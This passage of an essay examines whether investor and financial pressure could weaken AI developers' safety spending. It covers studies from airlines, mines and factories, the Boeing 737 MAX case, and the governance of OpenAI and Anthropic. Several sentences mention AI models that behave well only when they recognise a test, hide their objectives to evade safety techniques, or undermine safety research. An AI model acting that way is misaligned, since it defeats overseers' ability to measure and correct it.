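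Fund managers have little to gain from pressing harder. In the example above, the fund gains $20 million from the safeguard, but a manager that charges clients 0.05% of their assets each year would earn only $10,000 a year more. Finding out whether the safeguard works could easily cost more than that. Other funds would benefit without paying for the research, so each has a reason to leave the work to someone else. Clients also compare an index fund with the market, so preventing a disaster wouldn't make the fund look better, because the market would rise along with it.

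A fund that wants to act has few ways to pressure a developer. BlackRock, Alphabet's largest disclosed outside shareholder, had only 2.5% of the votes at the 2026 meeting. An index fund also can't easily sell a company's shares in protest, because it has promised to follow an index. If several funds tried to make competing developers slow down together, they might be accused of organizing a cartel.

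Index investing also weakens the effect of safety on a developer's ability to raise money. Axios expects most institutional investors, in effect, to spread their money across the big AI companies instead of trying to pick a winner. Money invested this way goes mostly to the largest companies, whether they are careful or reckless. A company with a safety mission might then lose less support than pessimists fear, but the mission would not attract much extra capital.

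### Which kinds of safety the market pays for

Customers are most likely to pay for safety when a failure would hurt them and they can tell which product fails less often. Reliability usually meets both conditions, so a developer that improves it can charge more or win sales. Protecting customers' data brings in money for the same reason, although buyers may have to judge it by audits or past incidents.

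Customers will usually pay for only as much security and monitoring as they need to protect their own business. They may see no benefit from the extra protection needed to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights. They also can't easily judge whether a developer tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities, so a careless company can make the same promises as a careful one. A developer could cut the extra security and testing and keep its customers, at least until something went wrong.

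The law can make some safety spending worthwhile for companies. In Tsoy's model, new penalties for accidents lead companies to spend more on safety, provided that better training can prevent most of those accidents. Moving existing liability from customers to the provider does not change that spending, because the provider raises its fees by the same amount. A required minimum level of safety also works, though a very strict one can slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. These results concern small, frequent errors. Fines would do less to prevent a disaster whose damage far exceeded what a company could pay.

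A long delay is the hardest safety measure to justify commercially, because customers wait longer for an improved model and shareholders wait longer for a return. Investors do not always object to a short delay. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its six-week delay in November 2026, though the rise could have had other causes. Six weeks is also a small part of the time in which investors hope to earn a return, so a board that wanted to wait a year could not infer from this case, or from shareholder votes asking for reports, that its shareholders would agree.

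## What happened to safety in other industries under financial pressure?

Companies in older industries have tended to let safety slip when a profit target was close or money was short. The average effect was moderate, though, and some profit-seeking owners made their companies safer. Anthropic has been a listed company for only a few weeks, so researchers can't yet tell from its record how it will respond to shareholders. Factories, mines and airlines have decades of accident records that researchers can compare with the companies' finances.

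### Giving up future profit to meet a target

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 finance executives and interviewed 20. They asked what a company would do if it looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target. About 80% of the executives said it would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than half said it would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

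Another question described an investment that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%, but would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, the executives put the chance of investing at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if investing would make it miss. At technology companies, the chance fell from 74% to 51%.

Only about a tenth of the executives approached took part, and they said what they would do rather than what they had done. The survey also didn't ask about safety, although it did ask about maintenance, which is closely related. Executives at 46 privately held companies were about as willing to cut spending or delay a project as those at public companies, so staying off the stock market may not stop a company from doing either.

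*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, using data from 2001 to 2011. Each year the private companies added fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, worth 6.8% of their total assets, compared with 3.7% at the listed companies. Private companies also responded more to new opportunities. When sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, they increased annual investment by about 1.2% of assets, compared with 0.3% at listed companies.

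The gap between private and listed companies might mean that private owners invest too much, so the three economists looked for signs of stock market pressure. In industries where share prices hardly reacted to earnings news, listed companies responded to investment opportunities as strongly as private ones. The gap was wider in industries where prices reacted more. Companies that went public without raising new money also invested less afterwards than before.

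These results are a poor guide to the leading AI developers, which are very large and spend heavily on research. Most of the matched companies were small by stock market standards, and the data did not cover research spending. The largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities even more than the private companies did.

### Injuries and accidents under financial pressure

The accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel tested whether earnings targets affect safety. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that companies that just met analysts' forecasts, matching them or beating them by a cent or two, had an injury rate about 12% higher than other companies. Caskey and Ozel focused on this group because these companies are more likely to have strained to reach their targets. *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing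 to Quarterly Earnings* (UCLA Anderson Review) adds that the study used more than 35,000 annual workplace records from 868 companies. The median was 4.24 injuries per 100 workers at companies that just met forecasts and 3.69 at the rest.

The two professors could not assign earnings targets at random, so they checked whether other patterns in the data fitted their explanation. Among companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where each worker produced more. The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries add more to a company's insurance costs, and at companies with large government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. If the link were a coincidence, it would be unlikely to weaken specifically where managers have more to lose from injuries.

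Pollution is a closer parallel to an AI disaster than workplace injuries are, because it harms people outside the company. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which American companies released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecast than when they were far above or below it.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) combined government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. The study compared each workplace with its own record in other years, so the result does not come from some workplaces always being more dangerous than others. Injuries in one year were not linked to the company's debt the next year, which is some evidence that injuries were not causing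 the borrowing.

Bad management could still increase both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore used three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due at that time.
- Throughout the period, changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

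Three tests compared workplaces whose companies had gained or lost cash with similar workplaces whose companies had not. Injuries broadly fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. Each test has weaknesses, and one covered only 19 oil companies, but a single hidden cause could explain the results only if it had similar effects in three unrelated situations.

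Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become less safe after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain more power to demand cost cuts.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin, roughly its profit as a share of sales, rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate the next year was about 7% lower. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own past, so it is unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety. She used the previous year's profits so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profits.

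The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines, and the largest ones showed no clear link between profit and accidents. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) had already found no overall decline in safety after 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes and competition increased.

In a later study of 133 American airlines, Peter Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal and less likely when it was well above or below it, according to his university, BYU. This fits Caskey and Ozel's finding about companies that just meet their targets better than it fits the idea that poor companies are always the most dangerous.

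A company with plenty of money can still neglect safety if stopping work becomes more expensive. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that American metal mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules when metal prices rose. Extra cash by itself reduced injuries, but higher prices also meant that each hour spent on safety gave up more valuable production, and this effect was larger. AI developers whose revenue is multiplying are more like these mines than like a factory that cannot pay for repairs.

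### How Boeing avoided retraining pilots

Boeing wasn't short of money when it developed the 737 MAX. It spent more than $40 billion buying back shares between 2013 and early 2019. But it was in a hurry to catch up with Airbus, its only large competitor. In December 2010, Airbus had announced a version of its A320 that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new airplane, which would have taken years longer than updating the 737. In July 2011, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. The next month, Boeing's board approved a 737 with new engines.

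Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to fly the new version without simulator training, which would save airlines time and money. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the new version required such training. A US House committee that investigated the crashes treated this goal as a major cause of them.

The new engines were larger and sat higher and further forward, so they could push the airplane's nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In an early design, MCAS needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the control surface on the tail by only 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, allowed it to move the surface by 2.5 degrees and let a single sensor trigger it, which meant one faulty sensor could force the nose down repeatedly.

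Telling pilots about MCAS would have made simulator training more likely. In an internal document from 2013, Boeing employees warned that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

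The directors had approved the project, but the judge in the shareholder lawsuit described earlier saw no evidence that managers had told them how MCAS could fail. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. Boeing sent pilots instructions and began changing the software while the planes kept flying. That December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, MCAS activated wrongly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

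Regulators around the world then grounded the airplane, in the United States for 20 months. Boeing's direct costs exceeded $20 billion. It also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, with most of the money going to airlines. Its board dismissed the chief executive. In January 2020, Boeing recommended the simulator training it had tried to avoid.

A rough calculation shows why the gamble could have looked attractive beforehand. The discount on Southwest's first order of 150 planes would have been $150 million. The same discount on all of the roughly 5,000 planes Boeing eventually sold would have been $5 billion. A manager who thought avoiding the training carried a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster would have expected to lose $200 million, far less than the $5 billion saved. At a 25% chance, the expected loss would have equaled the saving. Directors who had never heard about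 the danger could not have questioned the manager's estimate, and these figures leave out the lives lost.

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the If Anyone Builds It campaign, argues that cutting corners is often profitable. It points out that Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, and Boeing are still giants in competitive industries. Boeing's survival is weak evidence for this, because airlines have only one other large supplier and Boeing would clearly have been richer without its crashes. But it does show that customers may be unable to punish a careless company by leaving. Customers could face the same problem in AI, where a few developers make the best models.

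Boeing's history is useful evidence about competition and about information that never reached the board, but it cannot show how much of the blame belongs to shareholders. Airbus is a listed company too, and a privately owned Boeing would still have wanted to win back American Airlines. The case also shows how a sales promise can make a cheap safety measure expensive. Using a second sensor and describing MCAS to pilots would have cost little in engineering, but either could have drawn attention to the software and put Boeing's promise about training at risk.

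### Evidence that investors can improve safety

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates at listed American companies fell after such purchases, so debt and the pursuit of profit do not always harm safety. The fall was 11% to 15%, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, and it lasted. Inspectors also found fewer safety violations. Companies with larger falls in injury rates were more likely to return to the stock market later, which suggests that the new owners profited from the improvement.

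*Private equity buyouts and workplace safety*, an earlier draft by Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), found no such fall in injuries at companies that were already private before the buyout. It linked the improvement at previously public companies to relief from the stock market's focus on short-term results. These findings are evidence against the view that profit-seeking owners neglect safety, but they support the narrower worry that quarterly targets harm it. They also show that more debt does not always mean more injuries, perhaps because an owner with firm control can choose to spend on safety despite the debt.

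The analysts whose forecasts create the targets may also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. These companies invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. This result and Caskey and Ozel's could both be right, because a forecast can push managers to cut corners in a particular quarter while regular questions from analysts make them more careful over several years.

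Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that stock markets are short-sighted in general. He points out that people have accused American companies of neglecting the future since at least the early 1980s. If that were true, the companies' profits should have suffered by now, but profits have been high as a share of the economy. Private investors should also have earned unusually large returns by funding the long-term projects that listed companies passed up, but Kaplan sees no sign that they consistently have.

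Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, adds that American companies' research spending has risen and that investors have paid high prices for shares in companies such as Amazon long before the companies made much profit. He doubts that traders are the main cause of weaker investment in equipment, because it has also weakened in some rich countries where stock markets have less influence than in the United States.

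These are good arguments against blaming every business failure on the next quarter's earnings. Investors in AI developers are willing to wait for profits, since they valued Anthropic at over $1 trillion while it was making an operating loss. But patience does not remove externalities. As Roe notes, a company that gains by polluting would have the same reason to pollute if its shareholders planned to hold their shares for 50 years.

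### A company that put safety first

When Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the aluminum producer Alcoa in 1987, he told investors that worker safety would be his first priority. Alcoa's safety record was already better than that of most American industry, but people were still dying at its plants. Cohn and Wardlaw mention one plant that had three fatal accidents between 1971 and 1988. Alcoa spent $4 million on safety improvements there in 1988 alone. Some measures were simple, such as a forklift speed limit of four miles per hour on one production floor.

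By the time O'Neill left in 2000, the rate of injuries that kept people off work had fallen from 1.86 to about 0.2 per 100 workers, and profits had grown several-fold. Acquisitions and aluminum prices also affected profits, so the safety program did not necessarily cause the growth, but it evidently did not prevent it. Looking for the causes of accidents also made the plants more productive, because it helped managers find badly run processes.

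Such a commitment can fade when a company's leaders or the demands on them change. DuPont was once so well known for safety that it sold safety advice to other companies. Michaels (2025), who ran the US workplace safety agency from 2009 to 2017, recalls that DuPont cut costs and let its safety program deteriorate while activist shareholders pressed for higher profits. This is one regulator's judgment, but he had received several reports of safety failures at the company's plants.

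### How much of this applies to AI

The direction of these findings probably applies to AI better than their size does. The 5% to 15% increase in workplace injuries is little help in estimating how much financial pressure might raise the chance of an AI disaster. Researchers could measure the effect on injuries because there were thousands of them. Fatal airline accidents were much rarer. Each airline in Rose's study had one about every six years on average, so she had to combine them with nonfatal accidents to get clearer results. Nobody could do a similar study of an AI disaster that has not yet happened.

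AI developers have frequent smaller failures to learn from, but these can give false comfort. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that US investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions. An AI developer could similarly conclude that its models were getting safer because they deleted fewer customer files each year, even as they became better at helping someone build a weapon.

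Feedback is also weaker in AI. A factory with many injuries pays more for insurance and loses working days, and Caskey and Ozel found that such costs protect workers. After an airplane crash, investigators can usually recover the flight recorders and identify the cause. An AI developer may not know that its model helped an attacker, or that a dangerous model behaved well only because it recognized a test. Alcoa's managers could see within months whether a new rule worked, but a board that pays to prevent a rare AI disaster may never find out whether the spending worked.

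Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines, and she suggests that the FAA may have supervised them more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut safety when profits fell. AI regulators are newer and have fewer established standards to enforce, so financial pressure could influence developers more. Even an experienced regulator can fail when it depends on the company for information, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, and AI regulators depend heavily on developers for information.

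AI developers have some protection from financial pressure that the companies in these studies mostly lacked. Founders with a majority of the votes can miss a quarterly forecast without losing their jobs, and investors already expect large losses. AI developers are closer to Boeing in 2011, when it had money but feared losing customers to a competitor. If an AI developer promises a launch date to a large customer, a test result that would delay the launch becomes expensive, as simulator training was for Boeing. The developer's managers then have a reason to describe the result as minor before it reaches the board.

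## Can special ownership and voting rights protect a safety mission?

Special ownership and voting rights can keep shareholders from removing a board that spends money on safety. They protect it much less when employees or suppliers threaten to leave, and they help only if the people who hold the power want to use it for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most elaborate arrangements of this kind, and OpenAI's has failed once.

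### How OpenAI's board lost to its employees

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money, but left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, but no duty to investors. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, limiting the earliest investors to 100 times what they put in. It advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

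On November 17, 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back four days later, after what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, calls an unprecedented employee revolt. The board faced pressure from several groups:

- Employees: more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk.
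- Microsoft: it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, ran the data centers that OpenAI depended on and had a license to its technology. It offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him.
- Other investors: several pushed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the board, although it owed them no duty.

The employees' threat to leave probably mattered most. If they had left, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with hardly any researchers, while Microsoft continued much the same work with the same people. The money at stake gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but so did loyalty to him and the board's refusal to explain itself.

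There is only weak evidence that Sam Altman's removal and return at OpenAI was a fight that safety lost to profit, though people often describe it that way. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that finished reviewing the removal in March 2024 attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required it.

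Two of the directors who voted to fire Altman later gave more detail. Helen Toner said in a 2024 interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by citing the review. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. If Toner is right, the directors doubted that they could supervise safety while depending on Altman for information, but nobody has shown that they were trying to stop a particular model.

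Sutskever also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He recalled that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Legally, she had a point, since the directors' duty was to humanity rather than to the company's survival. The board could destroy the company, but the staff would then have moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit had a say over safety, and AI development would not have slowed for long.

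### What the attorneys general required in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganization in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business and mainly do charitable work. Investors had made some kind of reorganization urgent. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, could halve a $40 billion financing if OpenAI did not reorganize by the end of 2025.

OpenAI also needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Attorneys general supervise charities, and can go to court if a charity gives away its assets or abandons its purpose. After talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The reorganization that followed in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general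 agreed not to oppose it, on conditions that included these:

- When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures, and can halt even a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

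The rule that directors must consider only the mission is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which lets directors weigh safety against shareholders' financial interests. An attorney general can also enforce the conditions without owning any shares. On paper, this gives OpenAI stronger legal protection for safety than any other leading AI developer has.

Most safety decisions still start with management. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's safety framework has an internal group assess a model's risks and recommend safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's safety committee can overrule that decision, but it stands if the committee does nothing. To stop a release, the committee has to learn about a problem and act before the launch.

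Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that she thinks the conditions protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she pointed out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter and Paul Christiano are exceptions, though Christiano can observe the company's board without voting. The foundation's 26% stake in the company also pays for its charitable work, so halting an important model would reduce what it can give away.

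Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. A jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He lost because he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to donors. Future challenges will probably have to come from the attorneys general.

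### Anthropic's trust and its founders' special share

Anthropic divides power between its founders and a group of outsiders. It has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg and Anthropic's prospectus describe:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
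| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

In most companies with a controlling shareholder, a founder who sells or donates enough stock eventually loses control. The Class F share would let each of Anthropic's founders keep a say even after giving away 98% of their stock. Anthropic can also issue more stock to raise money for chips without diluting the share's voting power.

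The founders' control has limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shares. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three of the seven founders left in it for 90 days. Public shareholders could then elect three directors, while the trust would still elect four.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They are paid but get no shares, so they don't lose money when a safety measure lowers the stock price. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance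 body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI safety, so they would need expert advice to judge a disputed test result.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trust still has a lot of indirect influence because it chooses most of the directors.

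Suppose the trustees want to delay a model and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release it. The trustees would first have to find out that he planned to release it. They receive advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but no published rule requires notice of every release. They would then have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace any who refused. Those directors would have to outvote the other three and order management to wait. If Amodei still refused, they would have to replace him. All this could be done in a few months, but it would be difficult in the two weeks before a launch.

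The decision to release a dangerous model may not even reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a release.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026. By October 7 the trust still had not replaced him, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie. For about five months before the share sale, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, but the empty seat could have decided a dispute over safety.

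### How Anthropic's founders could overrule the trust

The trust's critics have long worried that shareholders could abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had still not published the agreement that governs the trust.

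Dissolving Anthropic's trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The shareholder vote may be easy to win, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes.

Requiring all seven founders to agree is a safeguard, because a single founder who sides with the trustees can prevent the trust from being dissolved. It also prevents outside shareholders from dissolving the trust by themselves. But it offers no protection if the founders unite against the trustees. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, gave NPR the example of Anthropic having to decide whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. The founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee",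 he said.

Employees would have a financial reason to join them. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, which averages about $44 million each if the total excludes the founders' shares. Under the earlier rough estimate, in which a six-week delay lowers the company's value by 1.1%, the delay would cost the average employee about $480,000, far more than the trustees would lose. But many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and someone with $44 million may not care much about another half a million.

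### What Anthropic told investors before they bought

Anthropic warned investors about the danger of AI. It also warned in its prospectus that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business, according to Nolan. Besides the warning about catastrophic or existential risks described earlier, which the filing acknowledges is a concern even inside the company, Anthropic told investors that:

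- its models could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention";
- the models do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or damage the training of later models;
- the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are;
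- a catastrophe could cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

A later version of the filing adds that Anthropic may fail to identify which abilities it needs to restrict, and that people may get around its restrictions.

These are unusual things to tell people about to buy shares. Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, putting the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

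The disclosure makes it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told about the danger or the founders' control. That should help a board that wants to delay a model. But the warning does not oblige Anthropic to do anything about the danger, and it would also help protect the company from shareholders if Anthropic released a model that caused a disaster.

On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. The founders have enough votes to keep this promise even if outside shareholders object. If the founders changed their minds, outside shareholders could not make them keep it, and the trustees could try only through the directors they choose.

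### Founder control without a trust

No trust or nonprofit chooses directors to protect a safety mission at Meta, Alphabet or xAI. Founders control the votes at these companies, so they could support a long delay even if other shareholders objected. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls Meta's votes while owning less than 15% of its shares.

As Meta's controlling founder, Mark Zuckerberg has been able to keep funding its virtual and augmented reality division, which has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020, despite objections from many investors. A founder with similar control who cared as much about AI safety could spend a similar amount on it. But founder control protects whatever the founder wants to do, which may not be safety.

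Google's history shows how hard it is for a safety-minded subsidiary to win independence from its owner. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more control over the AI they developed. Google ended the talks in 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year. Demis Hassabis still runs Google DeepMind, but Alphabet makes the final decisions.

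Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation, but the company dropped that status in 2024. Controlling owners can usually remove a voluntary legal commitment like this as easily as they adopted it. Anthropic's trust is harder to remove because the founders must all agree.

Keeping control does not seem to cost founders much money. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control improves a company, because founders of the most promising companies can demand special votes and still find willing investors. But a developer with strong prospects can evidently keep shareholders from controlling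 its safety mission and still raise a lot of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, counting shares sold by existing holders, and another $26 billion in a private sale.

### Who guards the guardians?

The *Harvard Law Review*'s argument about amoral drift, described earlier, applies to Anthropic as well as to OpenAI. Anthropic's share classes give Amazon and Google no general votes, but the company still depends on its researchers and its suppliers of computing power.

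After the 2023 crisis, Tallarita argued that even creative corporate structures would struggle to contain the profit motive, and that directors independent of shareholders do not necessarily make better decisions for society. He told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reason to pressure the company.

Others doubt the trust in particular. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, repeats comments made to *The Verge*. One former Anthropic employee did not believe that the trust had any meaningful power. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, did not expect the trust to be a key part of governance once the company was public, because it has no say over daily decisions.

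In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) have almost the opposite worry, that the people who protect a mission could have too much power and answer to nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic both raise billions of dollars from investors who want a profit, then let what Fried and Reiter call "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. The two scholars found only one earlier company that had done this, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

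When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own members. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by pulling pension money out of Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there, and the independent board sued Unilever. Fried and Reiter say the board caused "double trouble" because the dispute hurt Unilever without achieving what the board wanted.

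Something similar could happen in AI. Suppose Anthropic's trustees, acting in good faith, misread a test and forced a six-month delay. Shareholders would lose billions of dollars, and customers might move to a developer that takes fewer precautions. Shareholders still could not vote the trustees out.

The case for the trust starts from the harm that an AI developer can do to outsiders. Anthropic's outside lawyers explain in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its founders expected AI to become immensely powerful before governments adequately limited the companies developing it. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the law on public benefit corporations lets its directors consider the public. But shareholders still choose the directors under that law, and the trust lets people who do not profit from the company choose most of them. In a draft prospectus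 quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Anthropic also defends the founders' special share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission."

Defenders can also reply to Fried and Reiter that investors bought their shares after reading about the arrangement, and could have paid less if they thought it would cost them money. This answers the complaint about fairness to investors fairly well, but not the worry that trustees could make a bad decision for everyone else.

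The founders' power to dissolve the trust would help if the trustees behaved badly, but the founders could use it just as easily against trustees who were right. Anthropic therefore cannot fully satisfy both the critics who worry about bad trustees and those who worry that this power weakens good ones. OpenAI has a partial solution, since attorneys general can go to court if the foundation neglects its mission. They have no stake in the company's profits, although they do face political pressure.

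Ben & Jerry's is only one case, and its guardians never controlled Unilever. Anthropic's trustees choose most of the whole company's directors, so they would have less need to fight management in court. But Fried and Reiter are right that having no financial interest does not make someone a good judge of danger. Frazier calls Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but he also calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

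### When investors, suppliers or staff threaten to leave

Anthropic can now withstand unhappy investors well. A shareholder who sells in protest lowers the share price but does not take money out of the company. Anthropic would suffer mainly if it needed to sell more stock soon, and it already had large reserves before it raised more than $100 billion in November. Meta and Alphabet can rely on their advertising profits. OpenAI is more vulnerable because it has postponed its own share offering, according to NPR, and must keep persuading private investors to fund its losses. The OpenAI foundation's power to replace every director does not let it compel anyone to invest.

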